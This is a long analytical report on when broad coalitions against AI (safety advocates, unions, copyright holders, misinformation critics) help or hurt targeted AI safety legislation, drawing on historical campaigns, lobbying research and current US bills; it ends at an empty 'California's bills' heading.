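# When broad coalitions against a technology help or hurt targeted safety regulation

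## What a broad coalition against a technology is, and how to judge its results

Campaigns to restrict a new technology often bring together people who object to it for different reasons. The opponents of nuclear power in the 1970s included neighbors of planned plants, engineers who feared an accident, and peace activists who linked reactors with bombs. Legislatures have responded to such alliances with a specific safety rule, a halt to the whole technology, or years of argument and no law. A similar alliance has now formed against artificial intelligence, so the older cases are of practical use.

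People who want rules to prevent AI catastrophes have to decide whether to campaign with people who object to copying, lost jobs or false content. The main reason to do so is to gain supporters. In spring 2026 Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* cited an NBC survey in which 46% of Americans had a negative impression of AI and 26% a positive one. Yet the largest AI safety protest in US history, held in San Francisco that March, drew only about 200 people. The public's anger is mostly about other things. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans working on AI safety, which found that people rank existential risk (the danger that AI destroys humanity) lowest among their worries about AI.

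The main reason against is that these groups disagree about both the threat and the remedy. Some critics of the industry dismiss talk of extinction as industry hype, Understanding AI reported, while some safety advocates think that local campaigners greatly exaggerate how much water data centers use. (The safety advocates also disagree among themselves about whether such allies are worth having.)

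The question became more pressing in November 2026, when Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. A letter from Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) to the two candidates for Senate majority leader combined the concerns of young people who cannot find a first job, families with rising energy bills, farmers short of water, and experts who expect a catastrophic incident. But the measures Hickenlooper requested mostly addressed the experts' concern. He wanted outside evaluation of AI systems, action on cyber and biological risks, and perhaps a ban on AI that improves itself without human control. One of the candidates, Chris Van Hollen, replied with a longer list. According to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle* (Giella, 2026), it combines mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies with developer liability, the cost of living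 near data centers, and export controls. The additional items might help or hurt the evaluation rule's chances of passing Congress.

### What the groups want

In this report, AI safety advocates are people who want to prevent disasters such as an AI-assisted biological weapon, a large cyberattack, or a system that escapes its developer's control. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), makes a fairly typical list of demands. Its rules would apply only to the handful of companies that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Government examiners would test these companies' models and inspect their safety practices, and the companies would have to report safety incidents promptly. In an emergency,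 senior officials could immediately halt a model's development or release, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The AI Kill Switch Act, described by Representative Lieu's office (2026) in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, is narrower and covers only emergency powers. It would make developers keep the ability to slow down or shut off their most advanced systems, and would let the Homeland Security Department order them to do so. Some safety groups go further than ARI and want all work on superintelligent AI to stop now.

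Copyright holders want companies to ask permission or pay before they train models on other people's work. The New York Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft for infringement, and both companies deny its claims, according to the Miami Herald. Unions want limits on the use of AI to replace or monitor workers, like the contract terms that Hollywood's writers and actors won by striking in 2023. Critics of misinformation want companies to label false content, restrict it, or be held responsible for it. *The People vs. AI* (Chow and Booth, 2026) lists such content among the things many Americans fear from AI, along with AI's effects on creativity and relationships.

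Meeting one of these demands does little to meet the others. A license fee paid to newspapers, for example, does nothing to stop a model from helping someone build a weapon. An alliance can therefore improve safety only through politics, by bringing votes, money, attention or bargaining power.

### Six terms

A *broad coalition* is an alliance of groups that oppose or want to restrict the same technology for different reasons. A current example is the coalition behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose signatories include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, and Pause AI, a group that campaigns to stop the most advanced AI development. *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (Dawn, 2026) reports that the signatories endorsed 34 principles under five themes, including keeping humans in charge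 and holding companies accountable. The Philadelphia Inquirer observed that the safety movement's new allies do not necessarily share its most extreme fears. Bipartisan support alone does not make a coalition broad in this sense. The Kill Switch Act, for example, has a Democratic and a Republican sponsor but is based on one complaint.

A *targeted safety rule* is a legal duty aimed at a defined hazard. The definition can be very precise, as in the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. According to her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July version defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon that the public could not otherwise get, a serious crime that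 the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents, and larger developers would also face a yearly independent audit.

A *moratorium* halts a whole activity, either for a fixed time or until a condition is met. In November 2025, Howell Township in Michigan halted data center development for six months. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill to ban new data centers until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. The best-known older case is Europe's halt to new approvals of genetically modified crops around the turn of the century. Campaigners can also ask a court for a halt. *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) announced a suit by the consumer group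 Public Citizen and three other nonprofits. ABC News, in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), described the suit's aim as a halt to further development at five leading companies. By contrast, an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would restrict one developer's model, on a written finding of imminent danger, and a final order would expire after 90 days unless the government made a fresh finding.

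*Stalemate* is an outcome in which most participants want some law but none passes, as happened when the US Congress tried to ban human cloning. AI safety legislation came close to a stalemate in September 2026. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not even manage to introduce a joint bill before the election.

The *fallback* is the set of rules that stay in force if no new law passes. For American AI, the fallback includes some rules, though people often assume there are none. Three states have enacted laws that require frontier developers (the makers of the most capable general-purpose models) to publish safety frameworks. ARI also wrote in August 2026 that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models, on criteria it had not specified. A new federal law would therefore replace or add to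 existing controls.

That makes *federal preemption* important, which is when a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. A draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Preemption can also come with strong duties. Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and also override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

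### When a coalition has helped

A coalition has helped safety if the hazard ends up better controlled than it would have been under the fallback, and better controlled than the safety advocates would probably have achieved with a narrow campaign for their own demand.

Both comparisons concern the hazard, so passing a law doesn't prove success. ARI complains that existing state laws require developers to publish safety frameworks but don't guarantee that the frameworks are adequate. Halting a project can also fail to reduce the hazard. Understanding AI reported that after residents of Matthews, North Carolina, stopped a planned data center, its developer proposed a similar project a hundred miles north. The residents got what they wanted, but people worried about what AI models can do gained almost nothing.

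The two comparisons can give conflicting results, in either direction. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose we could score control of a hazard from 0 to 10.

| Situation | Fallback | Narrow campaign | Broad coalition | Better than fallback? | Better than narrow campaign? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partners make a law likelier but weaker | 2 | 4.4 | 3.8 | Yes | No |
| A weak preemptive law is going to pass anyway | 4 | 1 | 3 | No | Yes |

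In the first row, the narrow campaign has a 30% chance of winning a strong rule worth 10. Otherwise the fallback, worth 2, stays in force. The campaign's expected score is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4. The broad coalition doubles the chance of a law to 60%, but bargaining with the partners cuts the rule's worth to 5, so the expected score is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8. If the coalition's law passes, the country will be safer than before, but the narrow campaign still had the higher expected score. The result depends on how much the partners raise the chance of passage and how much they weaken the rule. If the rule were worth 7 instead of 5, the coalition's expected score would be 5, which is higher than both the fallback and the narrow campaign's score.

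The second row starts from decent state laws, worth 4, and a Congress determined to override them. The narrow campaign is too weak to change the bill. The broad coalition cannot stop it either, but gets some federal duties written in. The hazard is then controlled less well than under the old state laws, but much better than it would have been without the alliance. By the two-part standard, this coalition has limited the damage but has not helped. An advocate choosing whom to campaign with should care more about the comparison with no alliance, since the old state laws are no longer available as a fallback. The comparison with those laws matters when she can still block the resulting law and is deciding whether it deserves her support.

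This problem arises in the current federal bills. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. ARI's proposal would let states legislate above a federal minimum. Two federal laws that impose the same duties on developers could therefore compare differently with the fallback, depending on what states had already done or were about to do.

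The standard doesn't account for the downsides of a restriction, such as the useful products that a moratorium keeps off the market, or for what the other partners gain. A union that wins a good contract clause through an alliance has good reason to call the alliance a success.

### How far earlier technologies are a guide

The comparison with a narrow campaign is harder, because nobody can observe a campaign that did not take place. A broad protest's effect on a rule is the probability that the rule passes with the protest minus the probability that it passes without it, and we can observe only one outcome from one of those two situations. If a rule was 70% likely to pass anyway and 80% likely with the protest, the protest added ten percentage points and deserves only part of the credit if the rule passes.

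The cases are also few, and they are not a random sample. Historians and campaigners remember the fights that had riots, accidents or mass marches. A technology that a few officials and scientists quietly abandoned tends to look in hindsight as if it had never been viable, so it goes unrecorded, and quiet, narrow campaigns probably do too. This would bias a comparison toward broad movements, by an amount that is hard to guess.

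AI also differs from earlier technologies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. The same obstacles recur in these works: AI progresses at unprecedented speed, private companies lead it where governments controlled early nuclear work, inspectors cannot count software as they can count uranium, and no shared shock like Hiroshima has produced agreement on the danger. Hatz also relays cautions from this literature about the method itself. Toby Ord points out that history offers no direct counterfactuals, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that nuclear control is a sample of one with a possibly biased record. Hatz herself worries that AI may change so fast that the most relevant analogy shifts before researchers have finished studying it.

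How fast a technology changes matters especially for coalitions, because alliances take time to build and a targeted rule can go out of date while the partners negotiate. Military value also matters. Nuclear technology had it, but power looms, modified maize and cloned embryos had little or none, so the governments that restricted them did not have to fear falling behind a rival army. These three cases may therefore make AI look easier to restrict than it is.

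The third difference is that some of the companies ask for rules. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, according to ARI. The nearest precedent is recombinant DNA, where the scientists doing the work called for the first restrictions. Companies that accept some regulation can make a narrow safety bill easier to pass, so a broad coalition has to achieve more to be the better choice. But they can also write the narrow bill to suit themselves, and then outside allies may be the only people strong enough to improve it. I don't think the older cases show which effect is larger.

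Hatz nonetheless defends the use of analogies between unlike technologies. In the works she reviewed, the nuclear record often served as a source of warnings or as a way to state exactly how AI differs, and neither use requires a close match. It is also useful to learn why a policy that worked for reactors would fail for software. Past coalitions can be instructive in the same way. Half a dozen cases cannot yield a success rate for broad alliances, but they can show how an alliance changed a result, if the evidence goes beyond the order of events. An amendment that a partner demanded, an offer that split the opposition, or a legislator's explanation of a changed vote is stronger evidence of an alliance's influence than the passage of a law after a march.

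## How different grievances are joined into one demand

A coalition influences a law mainly through what it asks for, so its choice of demand matters as well as its size. Coalitions usually develop and pursue a demand in four steps. People begin with separate complaints. Someone then describes a common culprit that could explain all of them, such as a group of reckless companies. The groups look for a shared demand, a measure against the culprit that every member will campaign for, and then campaign for it together. Movements go back and forth between these steps and often revise the description of the culprit when a new group joins.

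What a coalition blames limits what it can demand. Suppose illustrators complain that AI companies copy their work, and parents complain about chatbots that form attachments with children. If both groups blame careless companies, both can support a law that makes companies pay for the harm they cause. A safety group might instead tell them that the main problem is that AI models aren't tested for knowledge about weapons. Such tests would address neither complaint, so neither group would have much reason to campaign for them.

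### Finding a common culprit

*Framing* means presenting a situation so that people see it as a wrong that someone should put right. The sociologist David Snow and his colleagues developed the idea in the 1980s, partly to explain why hardship alone does not produce protest. People rarely organize against what they see as bad luck, so an illustrator who loses a commission to an AI model is more likely to organize if she sees the loss as theft.

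Research on framing often treats it as a kind of marketing, in which leaders package ideas to attract recruits. Schurman and Munro (2006), in *Ideas, thinkers, and social networks*, objected that this ignores where the ideas come from. They interviewed campaigners against genetically modified (GM) crops, who had spent about two decades working out their case before gaining a mass following.

Much of that work was research. Jack Doyle, an environmental advocate who had worked on energy, documented in a 1985 book how oil and chemical companies were buying up the seed industry. The campaigners also developed their ideas in mixed groups. In 1987, about forty people from 22 countries who worked on farming, development and technology met in Bogève, France, and wrote a joint declaration. Schurman and Munro found that moral anger held the campaigners together, although some directed it at corporate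 greed and others at scientists "playing god" with nature.

Opponents of genetic engineering kept adding to their objections. In the mid-1970s they worried mostly about the health of laboratory workers and the release of modified organisms. After the US Supreme Court allowed a patent on a modified bacterium in 1980, they also objected to companies owning living things, which mattered to farmers who replant their own seed. In the 1990s, environmental scientists joined them and raised more specific worries about allergies and wild plants. Three American groups had staff working on the subject in the 1970s, fourteen in the 1980s and nearly thirty in the 1990s.

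Schurman and Munro conclude that without the early thinking there would have been no movement in the 1990s. This is hard to verify, because much of their evidence comes from the activists themselves and GM foods also reached the shops in that decade. A convincing account of who is to blame may be necessary for a broad movement, but it is clearly not enough, since American and European campaigners constantly exchanged ideas and only the Europeans gained a broad popular base. Schurman and Munro attribute that difference to institutions, culture and politics.

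In France, a farmers' union changed who or what it blamed, and this affected what it could demand. The anthropologist Chaia Heller spent time with the Confédération Paysanne, the country's second-largest farming union, in the late 1990s. Its members were mostly smallholders, and they objected to GM crops on economic grounds from the start, according to her *Food, Farms & Solidarity* (2013). Farmers in India had told them about patented seeds, which growers may not save and replant. But when the union began its campaign in 1997, it talked in public mainly about risk, especially from maize containing antibiotic-resistance genes, partly because its leaders did not want to seem backward or opposed to science.

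The union's leaders disagreed about the remedy. Those who emphasized risk, such as Guy Le Fur, generally wanted the government to judge each crop on the scientific evidence. José Bové and René Riesel regarded GM crops as an unjust form of agribusiness, and their wing of the union wanted a ban or a moratorium. Each remedy followed from its supporters' objection, because a test can show that a type of maize doesn't cause allergies, but that doesn't address an objection to its being patented.

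In January 1998, Bové, Riesel and about a hundred other farmers broke open sacks of GM maize at a storage plant in Nérac, spread three tons of it across the floor and hosed it with water. At their trial, they brought in scientists to testify about risk, and they also attacked corporate greed and defended the independence of small farmers. They received suspended sentences and weeks of press coverage. From 1999, according to Heller, the union gave much more prominence to its social and economic case, which was now about globalization. She doesn't establish how much this contributed to Europe's halt on new GM approvals, but the globalization argument gave the union common ground with farmers and activists who had little interest in antibiotic resistance.

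The essay *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* recommends that AI safety advocates join unions, churches and protest movements around a shared concern about concentrated power. This concern would probably attract more partners than the risk of losing control of an AI system. But a thoroughly tested model can still make a few companies very powerful, so people who join because they worry about concentrated power may not care much about a testing rule.

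### Agreement without shared reasons

Groups can also share a demand without agreeing about who or what is to blame. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) calls this an *incompletely theorized agreement*, a term from constitutional law. People set aside their disagreement about principles and agree on a particular measure. The paper recommends this when the disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a practical problem is urgent. One of its examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments with very different philosophies accepted.

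AI researchers have disputed whether to focus on present harms or long-term dangers, but both camps could support, for example, rules against AI-made disinformation. One camp might want to protect voters now, while the other might think that a badly informed society would mishandle later dangers.

Such an agreement is stable as long as the measure serves every member's purpose. Stix and Maas warn that it can break down when the technology changes, because the members have never discussed where their agreement ends. The agreement can also cut short a discussion that might have led them to a better measure. Stix and Maas consider agreement on a vague principle the worst outcome. A regulator could enforce a certification scheme with named safety tests, but not a call for "responsible AI development", which also hides the members' disagreements. Their proposal was addressed to scholars, who risk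 less money by compromising than a union or a publisher does.

A *conflationary alliance* depends on its members using one word for different things, often without noticing. *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (Critch, 2023) gives the example of "consciousness". Over about ten years, Critch asked some thirty people, mostly academics, what they meant by the word. Some meant the ability to examine their own thoughts, others being awake, and others feeling pleasure and pain. When he told people about the other answers, more than 80% seemed surprised. Almost all of them could still agree that consciousness is valuable, because each was thinking of something they valued.

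The more meanings such a word covers, the larger the alliance can be. Critch reasons that lasting alliances are the ones that resist defining the word, deliberately or from habit, because a clear definition would split them into smaller groups. His evidence is thin. He reported the conversations from memory and did not test the idea on political campaigns. One reader who reviewed the post thought his method could not support his conclusion, but found the concept valuable. Critch suggested that "safety" might be another such word, and people in AI politics use it both for preventing a catastrophe and for protecting children from chatbots.

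A conflationary alliance, whose members mean different things by the same word, can survive for years on speeches and petitions that never define it. Drafting a bill forces a definition, which may leave out what some members wanted. The FRONTIER Act's high threshold for a catastrophic risk, for example, excludes most of what a worried parent means by unsafe AI. Members who have knowingly agreed on a measure are less likely to be surprised by the bill's text. A conflationary alliance may well be larger, but it will tend to lose members once drafting starts, which is when safety advocates need them most.

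### An invented example with four groups

This table is an invented example of how four groups might choose among eight measures. "Want" means a group would campaign for the measure, and "accept" means it would neither help nor object.

| Measure | Safety advocates | Copyright holders | Unions | Critics of misinformation | Groups that want it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-release testing for dangerous abilities | Want | Accept | Accept | Accept | 1 |
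| Payment for training data | Accept | Want | Accept | Oppose | 1 |
| Notice before automation | Accept | Oppose | Want | Accept | 1 |
| Labels on synthetic media | Accept | Accept | Want | Want | 2 |
| Whistleblower protection | Want | Want | Want | Want | 4 |
| Liability for harm | Want | Want | Accept | Want | 3 |
| Halt to large training runs | Want | Want | Want | Accept | 3 |
| No federal preemption | Want | Want | Want | Want | 4 |

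The two objections come from the groups' other interests. Copyright holders include publishers, who may want to automate some of their employees' jobs without notice. Critics of misinformation fear that companies required to pay for good journalism will train their models on free, less reliable material instead.

If the coalition asks only for what all four groups will campaign for, its demands are whistleblower protection and no federal preemption of state laws. Both are procedural, because they settle who may speak or make rules without deciding which harm matters most. An employee with legal protection could reveal a dangerous test result, a store of pirated books, a plan to replace staff or an ignored warning about fake videos. Each group can also pursue its own goals through state legislatures, so each wants them to remain free to act.

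If the minimum is three groups, liability and the halt also qualify. These measures are broad. A halt would mean fewer dangerous models, less copying and slower automation, but critics of misinformation would gain less because existing models can make convincing fakes. Pre-release testing is technical and addresses one hazard, so three of the four groups gain little from it.

The coalition could also follow a weaker rule and drop only the measures that somebody opposes. Six of the eight would then remain, including pre-release testing. But only the safety advocates would lobby for the testing rule, and a legislator who left it out would annoy only them. A technical measure can therefore be on a coalition's list without most of the coalition lobbying for it. To change that, the groups would have to agree to campaign for each other's measures.

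Different guesses would change the counts. Unions whose members build data centers, for instance, might oppose a halt. The groups also agree less on the sweeping measures than the table suggests. Safety advocates would want the halt to last until developers can show that they control their systems, copyright holders until companies pay, and unions until contracts protect jobs. A group whose condition is met has little reason to keep supporting the halt.

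### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The coalition behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 went through a similar process. The Future of Life Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, brought about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans. Its *Keep The Future Human* (2026) gives the dates as January 26–28. According to Nguyen's *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), the guests included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives and progressive organizers, and none knew beforehand who else was coming. The organizers invited nobody from the AI industry, because they had seen corporate interests come to dominate other meetings.

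The declaration's signatories cover an unusually wide political range. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists Steve Bannon, the former national security advisor Susan Rice, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. By December 2026, 908 individuals and 313 organizations had signed it.

In the preamble, the institute criticizes a "race to replace" people, first as creators, counselors, caregivers and companions, and then in most jobs and decisions. Almost every group can find its own complaint in that phrase. An actor can read it as a warning about lost work, a pastor about lost relationships, and a safety advocate about lost human control over machines. The phrase could therefore support a conflationary alliance, but these members seem well aware of their differences. Nguyen describes them as political opponents in a strategic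 alliance.

Thirty-three principles follow the preamble (Dawn's report counted 34). Their five themes are human control of AI, limits on concentrated power, the protection of childhood, family and other human experience, personal liberty, and the accountability of AI companies. Four of the eight measures from the invented example appear among the principles in some form: testing of chatbots before release, labels on AI-generated content, legal liability for developers, and a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

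The declaration omits payment for training data and notice before automation, the two measures that a member of the invented coalition opposed. This fits the weaker rule, under which a coalition keeps whatever nobody objects to. Nguyen reports that 94% of those at the meeting approved even the least popular position. Signing a statement also takes much less effort than lobbying for a bill, so a group has little reason to strike out a principle it merely accepts. But the declaration also omits whistleblower protection and opposition to federal preemption, which should have been easy to agree on. It therefore supports the idea that sweeping measures survive, but not that procedural ones do. Perhaps the drafters thought legal procedure didn't belong in a statement of principles.

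The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a union body that signed the declaration, published some of the missing demands separately. In a supplement, it said it supported the "spirit" of the principles and asked for wider collective bargaining, a system of worker training and stronger copyright protection. These demands were presumably closer to its members' daily concerns than a ban on superintelligence.

The declaration leaves the hardest definitions open. It has no definition of superintelligence, and it does not establish who would judge whether scientists agree or how much public support is enough. "Powerful" AI systems must have an off-switch, but there is no threshold for power like the spending and computing limits in ARI's proposal. Even the testing principle is less useful to safety advocates than it first appears. The harms it names are suicidal thoughts, worsening mental illness and similar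 dangers of chatbots, with "other known harms" added at the end. Congress could satisfy much of it with a law that never mentions biological weapons. (A separate principle requires outside review before anyone develops highly autonomous systems that may be hard to control.)

Vagueness helped a little with the public. In the institute's own polling, 83% of respondents agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, according to Hardin, while 69% wanted a ban on superintelligence until it is proven safe. The more specific demand still had a large majority, so the safety advocates might have lost fewer supporters by being precise than the idea of a conflationary alliance suggests. However, people can support a demand in a poll without agreeing on a definition or giving anything up.

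### Joint campaigns

A march in London in February 2026 had a simpler demand. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reported that about 300 people at the peak walked past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, in what was then the UK's largest AI protest. Pause AI organized it with Pull the Plug, a new group founded by a former film story editor and a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion.

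The marchers' complaints differed widely, but they all blamed the technology companies. Illustrators objected to companies copying their work, many people mentioned data centers and water, and a computing graduate worried about human extinction. One speaker, who had won a class action against Apple, talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Outside Meta's office, the host asked the crowd whether they trusted the technology companies to protect their jobs, their data and their children, and they shouted "no" each time.

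Maxime Fournes, who runs Pause AI's global organization, told the marchers that they had all reached the same conclusion, to slow down. Pull the Plug also wants legally binding citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public would decide how companies develop AI. The sweeping demand to slow down and the procedural demand for assemblies both fit the pattern in the invented example better than the declaration does. But people could agree to slow down without agreeing on which work should slow down or for how long. A musician at the march told Transformer that he wanted a licensing scheme to permit legitimate uses of AI. Depending on what counted as legitimate, his scheme could allow the large training runs that Pause AI wants to stop.

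A march that combines many complaints can convince a legislator that AI is unpopular, but she will not learn much from it about any one danger. For safety advocates, this matters less if a good testing bill already exists and only lacks votes than if legislators would pass the necessary rule only after they understood how developers could lose control of an advanced system.

Coalitions can oppose a measure more easily than they can pass one, because they don't have to agree on the text of a law. The Teamsters, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals all fought a 2025 federal plan to preempt state AI laws, and the Senate removed it, as The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) reported. These groups didn't have to agree on how states should use their powers, because the states would keep them if the plan failed. Amba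 Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said after that fight that people can easily agree on what they don't want but find it harder to decide what they do want.

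## What adding partners does to a bill's chances

Groups that campaign for each other's measures are making the kind of bargain that political scientists call *vote trading* when legislators do it.

### Vote trading among three legislators

Suppose a legislature has three members. One wants a testing rule for AI models, another wants employers to give notice before they automate jobs, and the third wants AI companies to pay for training data. Each measure is worth +5 to the member who wants it and −3 to each of the others.

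| Put to the vote | Testing member | Notice member | Payment member | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing alone | +5 | −3 | −3 | Fails 1–2 |
| Testing and notice | +2 | +2 | −6 | Passes 2–1 |
| All three measures | −1 | −1 | −1 | Fails 0–3 |

Adding partners helps a bill up to a point and then hurts it. Each measure fails by itself because two of the three members lose from it. The members who want testing and notice can win by combining their measures, since each gains 5 and loses only 3. The member who wants payment loses 6 but is outvoted. If she joins and adds her own measure, each member gains 5 from one measure and loses 3 from each of the other two, a net loss of 1, so nobody votes for the package.

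A package of *k* measures is worth 5 − 3(*k* − 1) to each of its sponsors, so the size of a workable coalition depends on how much its members dislike each other's measures. If each sponsor lost 2 instead of 3 from each of the other measures, the package of three would give everyone +1 and pass unanimously. In the earlier example with four groups, members would lose almost nothing from a package until it included one of the two measures that somebody opposed.

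Trading votes is harder in larger legislatures because a majority requires more partners. Among five members, a package of two measures gets only two of the three votes it needs, and a package of three leaves each sponsor with a net loss of 1. No trade can succeed unless the members dislike each other's measures less.

Putting both measures to one vote also prevents members from going back on a vote trade. If the legislature voted on testing first, the testing member could gain her 5 and then vote against notice to avoid losing 3. But bundling can cause a measure that nearly everyone supports to fail, as happened when Congress tried to ban human cloning.

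### What diverse support tells a legislator

Many partners in a lobbying coalition help a bill by endorsing it, even though they get nothing written into it. Their endorsements are useful to a legislator who doesn't understand the bill well or know how voters will react to it. Twenty-five letters from unions, churches, parents' groups and publishers suggest that the bill would be popular in many districts, while a hundred letters from AI safety groups show only that one community cares. The broader support also suggests that the bill has survived criticism from several sides, since groups that usually disagree have to work to reach a common position.

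Congressional committee chairs can take up only a small share of the bills that members introduce, and they prefer not to spend time on bills that will die later. LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress* argues that diverse supporters have access to a wide range of legislators, so their support gives chairs an early sign that a bill can survive the later stages.

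Partners also create problems. Someone has to coordinate them, and they may ask for a weaker or vaguer bill in return for their support. A group can damage its reputation by appearing beside an unusual ally. For example, a pastor who endorses a bill with Pause AI may have to explain the alliance to his congregation. Members may not work equally hard, but Heaney and Leifeld argue in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions* that a mix of parties in a coalition may encourage members to contribute more if they see bipartisanship as a sign that the coalition will win.

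### Salient and obscure issues

Whether the signal outweighs these drawbacks seems to depend on how many others are lobbying. In *When Diversity Works* (2019), Junk compared 122 coalitions on 50 political issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom, counting a coalition as successful if it got the policy it wanted. Diverse coalitions were significantly more successful than uniform ones on salient issues, meaning those that drew a lot of attention from lobbyists, but less successful on obscure ones. An issue can be salient in this sense without the public noticing it.

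Junk offers two explanations. When many groups are fighting over an issue, policymakers worry more about the political consequences of a decision that lacks broad support. Competition also gives members of a diverse coalition more reason to settle their differences and work efficiently. On an obscure issue, policymakers have little backlash to fear, but the coalition still has to spend time reaching agreement.

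In *Success through cooperation*, a companion study of 50 issues in the same countries, Junk (2019) found that groups that worked actively with others had more perceived influence, which is not necessarily the same as changing a law. The gain was largest for groups that spent little on the issue and faded for the biggest spenders. A small safety group might therefore gain a lot from a large union's help, while the union gained little. Junk calls it an open question why wealthy groups join. They may want to improve their public image, or expect their partners to return the favor on another issue.

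American evidence is less encouraging for weak groups. Dwidar, in *Power to the partner*, examined comments that more than 12,000 organizations sent to federal agencies between 2004 and 2015. Lobbying in coalitions significantly increased the influence of mainstream groups but not of groups that represent minorities. Those groups gained influence when they had more elite partners. *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking* likewise found that, for groups representing women, people of color, Native nations and the poor, working in a coalition was not by itself associated with more influence, but coalitions with diverse types of organizations and more money had more influence.

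### Comments on federal rules

After Congress passes a law, federal agencies usually write the detailed rules. They publish a draft, invite comments and must respond to them in the final version. This process would matter for AI if Congress ordered an agency to test frontier models but let it choose the tests.

Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, studied comments that groups had signed jointly on nearly 350 rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. To measure influence, she explained in an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019), she stripped headings, footnotes and common words from the documents, then used plagiarism-detection software to find phrases that appeared in both a comment and the final rule. Because commenters often quote the draft rule, which could create false matches, she removed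 those quotations by hand from about 225 comments. The scores after this change had a correlation of about 0.92 with the original scores.

Agencies favored coalitions that combined different types of organization, such as a company and a civil liberties group, and Dwidar called the effects striking. Agencies did not favor coalitions that were bipartisan or dominated by business. An agency might therefore care less that the coalition behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* is politically broad than that it includes both unions and churches.

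Dwidar also found that coalitions had more influence when salience was low. This finding and Junk's can both be right, because Dwidar's result on salience is about coalitions in general, while Junk compared diverse coalitions with uniform ones. The invented chances of success below give an example.

| Issue | Uniform coalition | Diverse coalition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obscure | 50% | 40% |
| Salient | 20% | 30% |

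Both kinds of coalition do better on the obscure issue, as Dwidar's result would suggest. The diverse coalition has the advantage only on the salient issue, as Junk found. If AI policy resembles this table, safety advocates should look for diverse partners now that many others are lobbying, but they had better chances with a narrow campaign before the issue became salient.

### Bills in Congress

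Lorenz (2017), in *Prioritized Interests*, measured the variety of industries, causes and social identities among the groups supporting a bill and subtracted the variety among its opponents. Bills with a higher net score were more likely to get committee consideration, which most bills never receive. He later analyzed more than 4,700 bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014. LegBranch reported that large coalitions tended to do worse than small ones, other things being equal, and that supporters' campaign contributions made no detectable difference.

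Lorenz subtracts the opponents' diversity from the supporters', so adding a partner may not help a bill. If copyright holders join a testing campaign and add a requirement to pay for training data, the supporters become more diverse. But universities and small software companies that did not object to testing might then oppose the bill, which would make the opponents more diverse too.

Two Republican initiatives of 2017 illustrate the pattern. The groups opposing repeal of the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law, were much more diverse than those supporting repeal, and repeal failed. More groups opposed that year's tax cuts than supported them, but the opponents were less diverse, and the cuts passed. The two bills also differed in many other ways, so they don't prove the pattern.

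Lorenz's data came from MapLight, a nonprofit that recorded groups' public positions on about a fifth of the bills in Congress and tended to choose salient ones. His results may therefore apply mainly to salient bills, the same kind on which Junk found that diversity helps. They don't show whether a union's support would help pass a technical bill that few people have heard of.

The association was stronger under divided government, when opposing parties control the presidency and at least one house of Congress. A bill then has to satisfy a wider range of people, so evidence of broad appeal is more useful to a committee chair. AI bills will be in this position from January 2027, when a Democratic Congress will face a Republican president, as in 2007 and 2008, one of the divided periods Lorenz studied.

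### California's bills

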